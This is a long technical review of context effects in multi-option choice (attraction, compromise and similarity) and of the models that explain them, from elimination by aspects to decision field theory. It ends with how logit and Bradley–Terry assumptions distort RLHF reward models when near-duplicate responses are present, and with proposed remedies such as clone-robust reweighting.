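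Frederick and colleagues then changed only how they displayed the options. In one experiment, people chose between a 73 per cent chance of winning $12 and a 28 per cent chance of winning $33, and the decoy was a 28 per cent chance of winning $30. The decoy raised the target's share from 21 to 37 per cent when the chances appeared as numbers, but only from 34 to 35 per cent when they appeared as the shaded part of a wheel. People who looked at such wheels estimated the chances correctly, and hardly anyone chose the decoy in either format, so they had not misread the wheel or failed to notice that the decoy was worse.

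The contrast was initially even sharper for televisions. With numerical quality ratings, adding a poor set as a decoy raised the target's share from 33 to 57 per cent. When photographs showed the picture quality instead, the decoy lowered the target's share from 53 to 35 per cent, a possible *repulsion effect*, in which the decoy makes the option it resembles less popular. The drop did not recur when 4,033 web users answered a similar question. In that survey, the target's raw share with numerical ratings was 29 per cent without the decoy and 28 per cent with it. An attraction effect appeared only after Frederick and colleagues assumed that people who picked the decoy were answering at random, and removed a matching number of answers from the other options.

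Across all the experiments, attraction appeared in four of five comparisons that used numbers alone, in two of five that combined numbers with pictures or words, and in none of the 27 in which people could experience an attribute directly or saw it presented without numbers. One of the 27 produced significant repulsion, with the share of an ordinary spring water falling from 70 to 52 per cent when a bottle labelled "Duck Fart Spring Water" was added.

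Other researchers also had trouble producing the effect. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports 91 attempts in 23 product classes. Only 11 gave reliable effects, fewer than expected from the size of the studies. Pictures and verbal descriptions of qualities again made the effect smaller.

Numbers may matter because they make certain comparisons easy. Suppose three cars do 25, 35 and 36 miles per gallon and cost $25,000, $35,000 and $42,000. Moving from the first car to the second costs $1,000 for each extra mile per gallon, and moving from the second to the third costs $7,000, so the second looks like good value. People can't do this calculation with the flavour of a grape drink. Payne had already reported a consistent finding by Oswald Huber, that people compare options directly on one attribute more often when the information is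 numerical than when it is verbal.

However, showing options as pictures may not be what prevents the attraction effect. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2022), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, note that animals show the effect with visual options, although people rarely do. They distinguish visual attributes that come in amounts, such as a bottle's volume, from those that do not, such as its colour. People can see how much worse the decoy is only when the attribute comes in amounts.

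By 2021 researchers were studying the exceptions in their own right. In *The elusiveness of context effects in decision making*, Spektor, Bhatia and Gluth (2021) review settings in which the attraction, compromise and similarity effects disappear or reverse. They group the causes under how the options are arranged in space, how concrete the attributes are, and how much time people have to decide. *Attentional Dynamics Explain the Elusive Nature of Context Effects* reports that the layout of the options on a screen can cancel an effect, and traces such reversals to changes in attention. *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* describes the attraction effect as fairly robust but dependent on the materials and the task, and cites experiments by Andrea Cataldo and Andrew Cohen among its evidence.

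Researchers have found the similarity effect in many settings and species, but Cataldo and Cohen reported in 2018 that a change in presentation format could reverse it too. A model that always predicts a similarity effect, as EBA does whenever options share aspects, is therefore as incomplete as one that always predicts attraction. People's comparisons seem to depend on how the options are presented, and EBA has no variable for presentation format.

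### Decision field theory

Psychologists responded to these effects with models in which preferences build up over time. Robert Roe, Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published one of the best known, *multialternative decision field theory*, in 2001. In this model, a person attends to one attribute at a time and keeps a running total for every option. Her attention moves between attributes at random, but more often to the important ones. She chooses the first option whose total reaches a threshold, or the one with the highest total when time runs out.

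At each moment, the total T(x) of option x changes to

new T(x) = s · T(x) − Σ k(x, y) · T(y) + V(x).

V(x) is x's value on the attribute she is currently considering, minus the average value of the other options on that attribute. The number s is slightly below 1, so old impressions fade. The sum runs over the other options y, and k(x, y) measures how strongly y inhibits x. Nearby options inhibit each other strongly, and distant ones weakly or not at all.

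The similarity effect comes mostly from shifts in attention. Suppose a car scores 3 for speed and 1 for cost, and two buses each score 1 for speed and 3 for cost. When the traveller thinks about speed, the car gains 2 and each bus loses 1. When she thinks about cost, the car loses 2 and each bus gains 1, so the buses' totals rise and fall together. She takes the car if she has thought more about speed by the time she decides. If she has thought more about cost, both buses are ahead, and small random differences settle which one she takes. She therefore takes the car about half the time and each bus about a quarter of the time, as in Debreu's argument.

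This resembles Tversky's account, because a randomly chosen attribute again favours all the options that are good on it. But unlike in EBA, the traveller never rejects an option permanently, so the car can recover when her attention returns to speed.

The attraction effect comes from inhibition. If the target scores 3 and 1 on two equally important attributes, the competitor 1 and 3, and the decoy 3 and 0, then averaged over both attributes the target and the competitor each gain 0.25 per step, and the decoy loses 0.5. Without inhibition, the target and the competitor would stay level. Suppose instead that s is 0.9 and that k is 0.1 between the target and the decoy and 0 elsewhere. The decoy's total is negative, so subtracting a tenth of it adds to the target's total. If all totals start at 0, the average path after three steps gives the target 0.82 and the competitor 0.68. The decoy does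 not raise the competitor's total because the two are too far apart to be linked.

The same links produce the compromise effect. The middle option is close enough to each extreme for the two to inhibit each other, but the extremes are too far apart to affect each other directly. When the middle option's total is up, both extremes' totals are down, so the extremes tend to rise and fall together. When the middle option is behind, the extremes split the choices between them, as the two buses do.

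Decision field theory explains the three effects by combining shifting attention with inhibition between nearby options. But it needs more parameters than EBA, and it produces the attraction effect only if totals can fall below zero.

### Decision by sampling

*Multialternative Decision by Sampling* (Noguchi and Stewart, 2018) starts from recordings of eye movements. People look back and forth between two options on a single attribute, most often the two most similar options, then move on to another pair or attribute. This pattern fits neither scoring the options one after another nor checking a single aspect across the whole set.

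In Noguchi and Stewart's model, the person makes a series of simple comparisons. She takes one value, such as the price of a car, and compares it with another price, either from the choice set or from memory. If it wins the comparison, the car gets one point, however large the difference is. The chance of winning depends on the relative difference. An advantage of 10 per cent wins half of the time, and one of 20 per cent wins almost always. Values that are close to other values come up for comparison more often. She stops when one option's score is far enough ahead of the average score of all the options. With their settings, this takes about two and a half comparisons in a typical experiment.

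The model produces the attraction effect in the beer problem with the decoy at $1.80 and a quality rating of 40. The target and the competitor can each win two of their four comparisons. The target can beat the competitor on price and the decoy on quality, while the competitor can beat both on quality. But the target's price and quality are closer to the other values on offer, so the model compares it more often and it collects points faster.

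The count comes out differently for the car and the two buses. The car wins two of its four comparisons, because it beats both buses on speed. Each bus wins only one of its four, against the car on cost, because the buses differ too little for either to win a point against the other. The buses are compared more often, but the car still gains from the second bus unless this doubles the rate at which they win points. In this model, an option that resembles another is compared more often, but the extra comparisons help it only if it is clearly better than the other.

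Because the model also counts remembered values, it predicts effects that EBA and decision field theory, in their usual forms, do not address. Noguchi and Stewart describe an experiment in which shoppers leaving a supermarket chose between a 55 per cent chance of winning £0.50 and a 15 per cent chance of winning £1.50. The more prices on a shopper's receipt fell between £0.50 and £1.50, the more likely the shopper was to choose the larger prize. In the model, £1.50 compares favourably with each of these prices and £0.50 does not, so each one widens the gap in value between the prizes.

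The same reasoning applies to values from earlier questions in an experiment. A prize of £200 is larger than five of the seven amounts £0, £10, £20, £50, £100, £200 and £500, but larger than only two of the six amounts from £0 to £500 in steps of £100. As this reasoning predicts, people who had seen many small amounts chose as if the value of money levelled off faster. If this is right, part of a person's apparent taste for risk comes from the questions they have just answered.

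Noguchi and Stewart report that their model accounts for the attraction, compromise and similarity effects as well as decision field theory does, and covers a wider range of other findings. They designed the model with these findings in mind, so an independent test would carry more weight. Neither model explains by itself why a photograph should remove the attraction effect, but both assume that people compare options on one attribute at a time, which pictures and some screen layouts may discourage. *Theories of Context Effects in Multialternative, Multiattribute Choice* notes that most dynamic models of these effects already include a component for attention, which is a natural place to add the influence of the display.

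### A direct comparison with logit and probit

In 2014, Nicolas Berkowitsch, Benjamin Scheibehenne and Jörg Rieskamp tested whether decision field theory, which explains the three laboratory effects, also predicts ordinary choices better than logit and *probit*, a random utility model whose errors follow the normal distribution. In two studies, participants chose repeatedly among consumer products described by several attributes. In one study, all three models predicted the choices equally well. For the other, the researchers designed choice sets for which the models made different predictions, and decision field theory predicted better. The same participants often showed more than one context effect, so the effects did not come only from pooling data from people with different habits.

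The more complicated model thus showed an advantage only when the choice sets produced the effects it was built to explain. These results give little reason to replace logit for ordinary sets without decoys or close substitutes. The case for replacing it is stronger when someone else, such as a shop, selects the options and can place a near-duplicate or a decoy beside the product it wants to sell.

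## Fitting the models when the features are unknown, 2004 to today

To fit elimination by aspects (EBA) to real choices, a researcher has to know which aspects the options have, and usually nobody does. Giving every possible group of options its own aspect soon takes too many weights to estimate. Görür and colleagues think this is why researchers have rarely used EBA to analyse data. In *Indirect scaling methods applied to the identification and quantification of auditory attributes*, Wickelmaier (2005) blames the lack of software. Programs for fitting the Bradley–Terry model were easy to find, but anyone who wanted to fit EBA had to write their own. In 2004 he and Christian Schmid published a program that fits EBA, preference trees and Bradley–Terry to choices between pairs.

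### Aspects supplied by the researcher

The user of the program lists the aspects of each option, and the program looks for the weights that make the observed choices most probable. If N(x, y) is the number of times people chose x over y, the probability of the data is proportional to

L = Π P(x over y)^N(x, y) · P(y over x)^N(y, x),

where the product runs over all pairs and Restle's rule supplies the probabilities. To test the model, the program compares L with the value it would have if the model reproduced every observed percentage exactly. Twice the difference between the two logarithms measures the misfit. If the model is right, the misfit should be about as large as the number of pairs minus the number of free weights.

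Wickelmaier and Schmid tried this on Rumelhart and Greeno's data, in which 234 people compared all 36 pairs of celebrities. With one aspect for each celebrity, which is the Bradley–Terry model, the misfit is 78.2, compared with about 28 expected by chance. Adding one shared aspect each for the politicians, the athletes and the film stars lowers the misfit to 30.2, compared with about 25 expected by chance. The test therefore rejects the Bradley–Terry model but not the tree model with the shared aspects.

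Accounting for shared aspects improves the prediction for two of the athletes. People chose Johnny Unitas over Carl Yastrzemski 75 per cent of the time, but chose them over Lyndon Johnson at similar rates, 25 per cent for Unitas and 22 per cent for Yastrzemski. Luce's rule would predict from the results against Johnson that Unitas beats Yastrzemski only 55 per cent of the time. The fitted tree predicts 71 per cent, because being an athlete makes up 58 per cent of Unitas's weight and 77 per cent of Yastrzemski's, and this shared weight cancels when people compare the two.

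Weights become harder to estimate as aspects overlap more. Wickelmaier and Schmid calculated noise-free choice frequencies for five options from weights they had chosen, then ran the program to recover those weights. Its estimates were within 0.07 per cent of the true values for the Bradley–Terry model and 0.25 per cent for a tree model. For an EBA model with ten aspects, one estimate was still off by 18 per cent after several restarts. The program searches in small steps, so it can stop at weights that fit better than any nearby weights but are not the best overall.

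The celebrities were an easy case because the experimenters had picked them from three professions. Zimmer, Ellermeier and Schmid (2004), in *Using Probabilistic Choice Models to Investigate Auditory Unpleasantness*, also built groups into their material. They used six technical sounds, such as a circular saw and a dentist's drill, and six natural ones, such as a waterfall and a wasp. In all 66 possible pairs, 74 listeners judged which sound was more unpleasant. The researchers expected a tree that separated technical from natural sounds. A tree did fit the judgements well, but its branches grouped the sounds by how intrusive and how loud they were rather than by origin. The wasp was the second quietest of the twelve sounds and the second most unpleasant, after the saw.

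When the expected aspects fail, a researcher can try others and keep whichever fits best, but this weakens the test. Wickelmaier and Sylvain Choisel had 39 listeners compare eight ways of playing the same music, from mono to five loudspeakers, using four excerpts. The listeners judged which version was wider, brighter, clearer and so on, for eight qualities. The Bradley–Terry model fit the judgments in 30 of the 32 combinations of quality and excerpt. The two failures, for width and envelopment, both involved a Steely Dan song in which some instruments play from behind the listener. Adding one shared aspect made the model fit in each case. The improvements on the likelihood ratio test were 8.7 and 12.9, where 3.8 is normally enough.

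However, Wickelmaier and Choisel point out that chance alone would produce about two failures in 32 tests. The additional aspects were also the best of many candidates, since eight options allow 246 different shared aspects. A strict correction for that many attempts would raise the required improvement from 3.8 to 13.8, which neither aspect reaches. The aspect for envelopment makes sense because it belongs to the versions that place no distinct instrument beside or behind the listener, but the one for width has no obvious interpretation.

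The same listeners also judged which version they preferred, on two occasions about six months apart. The Bradley–Terry model passed all eight tests on these preferences, each time with a smaller misfit than chance alone would normally produce. The test assumes that all the answers are independent, but when a listener has a steady ranking, their 28 answers depend on one another. The test may therefore miss real effects of similarity in data of this kind.

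A researcher can also ask people about features before asking them to choose. In another of Wickelmaier's experiments, listeners heard three sounds and said whether the first two had something in common that the third lacked, without having to name it. If the answers are consistent enough, the researcher can work out which sounds share which features. This worked for most of 18 listeners with simple artificial sounds, but failed for about half of the listeners with recorded music. Wickelmaier used the features to decide which qualities to ask about, not as aspects in a model of choice, so it is still unknown whether the features people notice are the ones that guide their choices.

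### Inferring the aspects from the choices

In 2006 Görür and colleagues estimated the list of aspects together with the weights. Their method is Bayesian, so it needs a prior probability for every possible list before any choices are seen. For this prior, they used the *Indian buffet process*, which Thomas Griffiths and Zoubin Ghahramani had introduced the year before.

The name comes from a story about customers at a buffet with endless dishes. The customers stand for options and the dishes for aspects. The first customer takes a few dishes. Each later customer takes each dish already tried with a probability that depends on its popularity, and then tries a few new ones. The third customer, for example, takes a dish that both earlier customers have with probability 2/3, and a dish that only one of them has with probability 1/3. A number α controls how many new dishes customers try. With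 nine options and α = 1, the prior expects about three aspects, but there is no upper limit, and the choice data can raise the number far higher. The order in which the options arrive does not affect the probability of the final assignment of aspects to options.

Nobody can calculate the probability of every possible list of features given the observed choices, so Görür and colleagues sampled likely lists with a program that starts from a random list and keeps revising it.

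1. For each option and each aspect that some other option has, the program decides afresh whether the option has the aspect. Suppose that three of the other eight celebrities have it. The prior probability is then 3/9, or odds of 1 to 2. If the observed choices are four times as likely when the celebrity has the aspect, the odds become 2 to 1, and the program assigns it with probability 2/3.
2. For aspects that belong to one option alone, the program considers five candidates with random weights and picks one of the 32 possible combinations in proportion to its probability.
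3. It proposes a small change to each weight and accepts or rejects it according to how well the new weight explains the choices.
4. It updates α and starts again.

After many rounds, the program visits each list roughly in proportion to its probability. In practice it sometimes got stuck, so Görür and colleagues gave every option one permanent aspect of its own, whose weight could shrink to almost zero.

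They first tested the method on simulated choices among trips to Paris and Rome, each with and without a small bonus, using 100 choices per pair. The program correctly found that the two Paris trips share something, as do the two Rome trips. But it split the bonus, a single aspect in the simulation, into two aspects of similar weight.

For the celebrities, they left out one pair at a time, fitted each model to the other 35, and predicted the missing one. The table gives the average prediction error, measured as a negative log-likelihood, so lower is better.

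| Model | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Always 50 per cent | 17.57 |
| Bradley–Terry | 4.66 |
| EBA with 12 inferred aspects | 4.50 |
| EBA with 15 inferred aspects | 4.31 |
| Tree with the three professions | 3.95 |
| EBA with unlimited inferred aspects | 3.92 |
| Observed percentages (best possible) | 2.89 |

The method predicted as well as the tree without any information about who was a politician, an athlete or a film star. Bradley–Terry achieved 88 per cent of the possible improvement over guessing, and the inferred aspects raised this to 93 per cent. Part of that gain came from a few pairs that Bradley–Terry predicted very badly.

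The professions do not appear in the program's lists, which typically contain 30 to 50 aspects for nine people. The tree predicts almost as well with only 12, so 12 aspects are enough to describe these choices. The poor results with 12 and 15 inferred aspects suggest that the right ones were hard to find. Görür and colleagues, however, conclude that one cannot know in advance how many aspects are necessary, and that this favours a prior without a limit. They accept that the lists are difficult to interpret, because many different lists give the same choice probabilities. They recommend the method for predicting choices and for measuring how similar the options are.

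### Which choices reveal similarity

The bonus that came out as two aspects illustrates a limit of all data on pairs. Suppose that Paris, Rome and London weigh 1 each, and that the trips to Paris and Rome come with a bonus that weighs 0.5. Each of these two trips beats London 60 per cent of the time, and they split evenly against each other, whether the bonus is one aspect that both share or a separate aspect for each. No number of paired choices can therefore distinguish the two cases. Choices among all three trips can, because London's probability is 1/3.5, or 29 per cent, if the bonus is a single aspect, and 1/4, or 25 per cent, if it is two.

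Larger choice sets are not enough by themselves, however. Suppose that 100 travellers choose between a car and a red bus and split evenly. Another 100 can also take a blue bus, and 50 of them drive while 25 take each bus. Logit fits the first group perfectly if the car and the bus have equal values, and it fits the second group perfectly if the car's value is twice that of each bus. It fails only when a single set of values has to cover both groups. The best-fitting set predicts that 57 per cent drive when there is one bus and 43 per cent when there are two, although half of the travellers drove in each group. With 200 travellers, this misfit is just large enough to reject logit at the 5 per cent level.

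Kohli and Jedidi therefore want the same pairs to appear in several choice sets. Without this repetition, a good fit for logit may reflect only the study's design.

Pooling choices from people with different tastes can produce the same patterns as similarity, and could have done so in the celebrity data. Tomlinson and Benson note that many data sets contain only one choice per person. Researchers can avoid the problem by having each person choose repeatedly from different sets of options.

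With suitable data and few options, researchers can search for aspects without a Bayesian prior. Kohli and Jedidi describe a 2016 study by Bentley and Seetharaman of households choosing among five brands. In this case, a researcher can start with one aspect for each of the 30 possible groups of brands, keep those that improve the fit, and then work out what the brands in each remaining group have in common. For longer lists of options, Kohli and Jedidi suggest starting with a simple tree and adding levels, then aspects that cut across the branches, as long as each addition improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity.

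### Models without named aspects

Machine-learning researchers have mostly given up on finding aspects and let the options affect one another directly. In the *context-dependent model*, which Arjun Seshadri, Alex Peysakhovich and Johan Ugander published in 2019, every option on offer can raise or lower the value of every other. In the form that Tomlinson and Benson use, the value of x in the choice set A is

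u(x | A) = u(x) + Σ p(z, x),

where the sum runs over the other options z in A, and p(z, x) is the *pull* of z on x. The choice probabilities follow from these values by logit. In their example, a diner likes a ribeye steak less, compared with fish, when filet mignon is also on the menu, so the filet has a negative pull on the ribeye.

If the car and both buses have u = 0, each bus has a pull of −0.6 on the other, and all other pulls are 0, the traveller is equally likely to choose either option in any pair and drives 48 per cent of the time when all three are available. EBA gives the same figures with an overlap share of 0.9. The model can also produce the attraction effect, which EBA cannot. A decoy that almost nobody chooses, with a pull of 0.5 on the target, raises the target's share from 50 to 62 per cent. Tomlinson and Benson call the model a random utility model, but it violates regularity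 in this example because the values change with the choice set.

This freedom can lead the model to poor predictions for new sets. Pulls add up, so if all the buses affect each other equally, each of three buses loses 1.2 and each of nine loses 4.8. The model then predicts that the traveller drives 53 per cent of the time with three buses and 93 per cent with nine, so adding more colours of bus makes her less likely to take a bus at all. The preference tree that agrees with the model on two buses predicts 45 and 36 per cent. Fitting the model to choices from larger sets would correct the pulls, but no single pull gives sensible results for every number of buses.

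Individual pulls are easy to read. A researcher can look up how much the filet lowers the value of the ribeye without knowing any features of either. But ten options have 90 pulls, and a researcher can't tell from them why one dish affects another. Pulls also can't be used to predict the effect of a new option. Someone who knows the weights in an EBA model can predict most of the effect of a new green bus, because it shares the aspect "bus" with the existing buses. In the basic context-dependent model, researchers can't estimate the green bus's pulls until people have made choices with it on offer.

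*ResLogit*, which Melvin Wong and Bilal Farooq published in 2021, adds a neural network to logit. It starts with an ordinary value for each option, calculated from quantities such as cost and travel time, and passes these values through a series of layers. In each layer,

new u(x) = u(x) − ln(1 + exp(Σ θ(x, y) · u(y))),

where the sum runs over all the options, and the weights θ(x, y) are learned from the data. If all the weights are 0, every option loses the same amount and the model is plain logit. Otherwise a slower train can change the value of the bus as well as its own. Wong and Farooq reported that ResLogit predicted travel choices better than a standard neural network and was about as easy to interpret as logit.

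The claim about interpretation holds for the starting values, because a researcher can read their coefficients for cost and time as in logit. It is less convincing for the predictions, because cost also affects every later layer through the values, and its coefficient no longer gives the whole effect of a higher fare. With one layer, θ(x, y) still shows roughly which options interact, but with many layers the effect of one option on another depends on all the tables of weights together. The researcher then has to change a fare and recalculate the probabilities to find its effect.

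## What a value learner gets wrong by assuming logit, 2020 to 2026

A value learner that assumes logit misjudges the traveller choosing among the car and the two buses, and the direction of its error depends on which choices it learns from. Under EBA with an overlap share of 0.9, the traveller chooses each option in any pair with probability 0.5. When all three are available, she takes the car with probability 0.476 and each bus with probability 0.262.

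If the learner sees only choices from the full set, logit fits them perfectly when u(car) is higher than u(bus) by ln(10/5.5), or about 0.60. The learner then predicts that she would choose the car over a single bus with probability 0.645, when the true probability is 0.5. If one unit of u were worth £10 to her, the learner would pay up to £6 extra to get her a car instead of a bus, although she does not mind which she gets.

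A learner trained only on choices between two options makes the opposite error. It correctly gives the three options equal values, but then predicts that she takes a bus on two thirds of her trips when all three are available. She actually takes a bus on 52 per cent of those trips.

The error in the values grows with the number of near-duplicates. With n buses and an overlap share of θ, a learner fitted to the full set infers that the car is worth

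n / (θ + n(1 − θ))

times as much as one bus. When θ is 0.9, this ratio is 1.8 with two buses, 5 with nine and 9.2 with a hundred. After watching her choose from the set with nine buses, the learner would predict that she picks the car over a single bus 83 per cent of the time.

More data of the same kind only makes the learner more confident in its mistake. Suppose it starts out thinking it equally likely that the car and the buses have equal values or that the car is worth 1.8 times as much as a bus. After a hundred choices from the set of three, the odds will typically be almost 80 to 1 in favour of the second hypothesis, which is wrong.

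### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers of language models use a value learner of this kind in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Annotators see a prompt and two responses, and pick the response they prefer. The developers then train a *reward model*, a neural network that scores responses, to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible under the Bradley–Terry model. Finally, they tune the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Some developers ask annotators to choose from longer lists, and use logit instead of Bradley–Terry.

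Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) argue in *RLHF and IIA* that choices between texts cannot satisfy IIA, because almost any text has others that mean the same. In their example, a language model guesses a person's favourite pet and can answer "dog", "cat" or "feline". If equally many people prefer dogs and cats, then under logit, adding "feline" lowers the share of "dog" from a half to a third, the same effect as adding the second bus.

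The *dichotomy model* used to study the consequences has two kinds of people and two kinds of message. Each person wants one kind of message and is indifferent between messages of that kind, so she is equally likely to pick any of those on offer. This is elimination by aspects (EBA) with a single aspect for each kind of message.

Suppose 60 per cent of people want the first kind of message, and every annotator sees two messages of that kind and one of the other. The two popular messages each get 30 per cent of the choices, and the unpopular one gets 40 per cent. Logit gives the unpopular message a higher score, by ln(4/3), and tuning pushes the language model towards what the minority wants. If the annotators had seen one message of each kind, the shares would have been 60 and 40 per cent, and logit would have scored the popular message higher.

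Xu and colleagues prove a general version of this result for questions whose k messages come at random from the original language model. Let ζ be the probability that this model produces a message of the popular kind. Training leads to a language model that produces only the unpopular kind, given enough data, if the share of people who want the popular kind is below

F = (ζ − ζ^k) / (1 − ζ^k − (1 − ζ)^k).

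F is the average proportion of popular messages in the questions that contain both kinds. Logit scores one kind of message above the other only if annotators choose it more often than its share of the list would predict. If popular messages fill 66 per cent of the places but get only 60 per cent of the choices, logit scores each of them below the others. This failure is more likely when the original model already tends to produce what most people want, because popular messages then fill more of the lists.

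With two messages, F is always one half, because a pair that contains both kinds contains one of each, so the majority's preference always wins. In the simulations, the original model produced the popular kind 80 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent of people wanted it. The trained models learned to produce the popular kind when the choice sets were pairs, but consistently produced the other kind when the sets were larger. The theorem covers the larger sets from four messages upwards, with F at 0.66 for four. With three messages, F is exactly 0.60, so the majority is exactly at the threshold.

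### Which training methods fail

The same theorem holds for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly to fit the choices. Xu and colleagues also examine two methods that use a message's probability under the language model as its score, both of which fail even with pairs. *Inclusive learning* is meant to produce each kind of message as often as people want it, and *sequence likelihood calibration* (SLiC) is meant to make preferred messages more probable than rejected ones.

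| Method | Two messages per question | Three or more |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, then tuning | Learns the majority's preference | Can learn the minority's |
| DPO | Learns the majority's preference | Can learn the minority's |
| Inclusive learning | Fails if the unpopular kind has many wordings | Fails in the same way |
| SLiC | Fails if the unpopular kind has many wordings | Not analysed |

Inclusive learning fails because it does not distinguish the probability of a kind of message from the probability of one wording. If 60 per cent of people prefer the popular kind in every pair, the method makes each popular wording 1.5 times as probable as each unpopular one. With ten wordings of each kind, the language model produces the popular kind 60 per cent of the time, as intended. With ten popular wordings and a hundred unpopular ones, it produces the popular kind 15/115, or 13 per cent,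 of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long responses, because there are many more ways to word an idea that takes a thousand words than one that takes ten.

They also tried the standard method on real text, with the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5, which tended to be concise, and GPT-4, which tended to add information, wrote the responses. GPT-4 also stood in for the annotators and was told to prefer concise answers 30 per cent of the time and informative ones 70 per cent. When each of the 800 training questions contained one response from each model, the reward model picked the preferred response in about 70 per cent of the test pairs. When each question contained one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4, its accuracy fell below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

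The reversal follows from simple arithmetic. The simulated annotators still chose a GPT-4 response about 70 per cent of the time, but three responses shared those choices, so each got about 23 per cent, against 30 per cent for GPT-3.5. Logit then predicts that GPT-3.5 beats a single GPT-4 response 56 per cent of the time. The experiment shows that using a large neural network does not avoid the problem, but it is weak evidence of how common the problem is, because the researchers chose the three-to-one lists themselves and used one prompt and no human annotators.

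Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert a choice from a longer list into several choices between pairs. The annotators have to compare the pairs themselves, because counting the chosen response as beating each of the others would not help here. Each choice of GPT-3.5 would count as three wins over GPT-4, but each choice of a GPT-4 response would count as only one win over GPT-3.5. Over 100 questions, GPT-3.5 would get 90 wins and GPT-4 would get 70, so GPT-3.5 would again have 56 per cent of the wins.

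*Beyond Pairwise* (2025) uses a family of choice models to train language models on choices among more than two options. One of these choice models is ordinary logit with independent Gumbel errors, so near-duplicates should distort its results in the same way. Most other researchers have stayed with pairwise choices and looked for faults in how Bradley–Terry combines them.

### What pairwise comparisons leave unsolved

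Asking people to compare only two responses at a time prevents near-duplicates from splitting choices between them. Adding a copy of a response would also leave the other scores unchanged if all the comparisons came from one person who followed Bradley–Terry exactly, but people do not follow it exactly, and annotators differ from one another.

Bradley–Terry constrains how the choices in different pairs fit together, because only the difference between two scores matters. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of training methods, lists this as one of the model's two key assumptions, along with transitivity, and reports that both fail in practice. Shared features are one reason, as with the trips to Paris and Rome. Suppose an annotator prefers an answer with its spelling corrected to the original 99 per cent of the time, but is indifferent between either version and a different answer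 on another theme. If she compares each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores predict that she picks the corrected version over the original 81 per cent of the time instead of 99, and over the different answer 68 per cent of the time instead of 50.

Near-duplicates can then distort the fitted scores even when the data are one person's pairwise comparisons. If the data contain ten paraphrases of the different answer instead of one, most comparisons involving either spelling are even splits. The best-fitting scores for the two spellings move closer together, and the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the corrected spelling falls from 81 to 58 per cent, although the annotator's preferences have not changed.

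When annotators disagree, adding a response to the data can also reverse the order of two others. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank the responses by average win rate. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) notes that this is the order given by the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Suppose that 51 per cent of annotators rank three responses a, b, c and the other 49 per cent rank them b, c, a. With only a and b in the data, a gets the higher score. With c included, b wins 49 per cent of its comparisons with a and all of its comparisons with c, so b gets the highest score.

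*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) presents a reversal of this kind as a violation of IIA, and proposes replacing Bradley–Terry with *maximal lotteries*, a voting rule that picks a response at random, with probabilities set so that no alternative beats the result on average. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) finds a related fault in the learned scores, which can contradict a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, even when every pair is compared equally often. In its example, the majority prefers a to b, a to c and b to c, but the scores put b first.

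This is not clearly a mistake. Almost half of the annotators rank a last and nobody ranks b below second, so one could reasonably call b the better response for the group. The case against the Borda count is much stronger if c is a copy of a response already in the data, because a copy adds no information about a and b.

Some researchers give up scores. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) develops a more general model of choices between pairs, partly because preferences can form cycles. Such a model could also fit the choices about the spelling correction, which contain no cycle. But it describes only pairs, so it does not predict how people would choose from three responses.

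### Reweighting the near-duplicates

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that copying a response can change which other response gets the highest score, even though the annotators see only pairs. In its example, three groups of annotators each follow Bradley–Terry exactly, but with different scores. One group has 40 per cent of the annotators and ranks the responses a, b, c from best to worst. The other two groups have 30 per cent each, and one ranks them c, a, b while the other ranks them b, c, a.

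Across all the annotators, a beats b 64 per cent of the time, b beats c 64 per cent of the time, and a beats c only 45 per cent of the time, so a has the highest average win rate. If the data also contain an exact copy of c, both a and b face c twice. Because b usually beats c and a usually loses to it, b's average rises above a's. The majorities form a cycle, so no ranking would satisfy them all, but adding a copy of c should not change which of a and b ranks higher.

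Their remedy keeps Bradley–Terry and changes how much each comparison counts. They represent every response as a point in a space, where similar responses lie close together. The weight w(x) of a response is the fraction of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. The learner then chooses the scores r that minimise

−Σ w(x) · w(y) · P(x over y) · ln [exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + exp(r(y)))] + (λ/2) Σ w(x) · r(x)^2,

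where P(x over y) is the observed share of choices for x over y and the last term keeps the scores from growing without limit.

In their illustration, three responses lie at corners of a unit square, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a fourth response is added very close to one of the responses weighted 0.375, those two together have a weight of 0.42, and the other weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The two near-duplicates thus count roughly as one response. In the example with three groups, if c and its copy split the weight that c had alone, the weighted win rates do not change and a remains on top.

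Procaccia and colleagues prove that adding a response close enough to an existing one changes the learned scores by an arbitrarily small amount. The proof assumes that annotators value nearby responses almost equally and that the data contain enough comparisons of every pair to show the true preference percentages.

Procaccia and colleagues tested the weighted method on 1,000 comparisons between descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. An OpenAI model wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator. They then built a second data set that added descriptions focused on restaurants, which are near-duplicates of those about food. This changed the topic with the highest average score from romance to art under the standard method, but hardly changed the averages under the weighted method. They present this as a single constructed case and do not claim to know how often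 near-duplicates cause trouble in real training data.

The method depends on measuring similarity correctly. In the test, the positions came from a program that turns text into a list of numbers. Two texts can be close by this measure even when the difference between them, such as an extra "not", matters a great deal to the reader. Such texts are duplicates only for some people, just as red and blue buses are not duplicates for someone who loves red.

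Reweighting also cannot fix the predictions about the spelling correction, because it keeps Bradley–Terry. If the two versions share half of the total weight and the different answer has the other half, the predicted preference for the corrected version falls from 81 to 74 per cent. This happens because the comparison between the two near-duplicates, which is the best evidence that the annotator cares about spelling, now gets less weight. In robotics, *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) had put a similar correction into the observation model itself, dividing the exponential of each possible movement's value by that movement's similarity to all the others.

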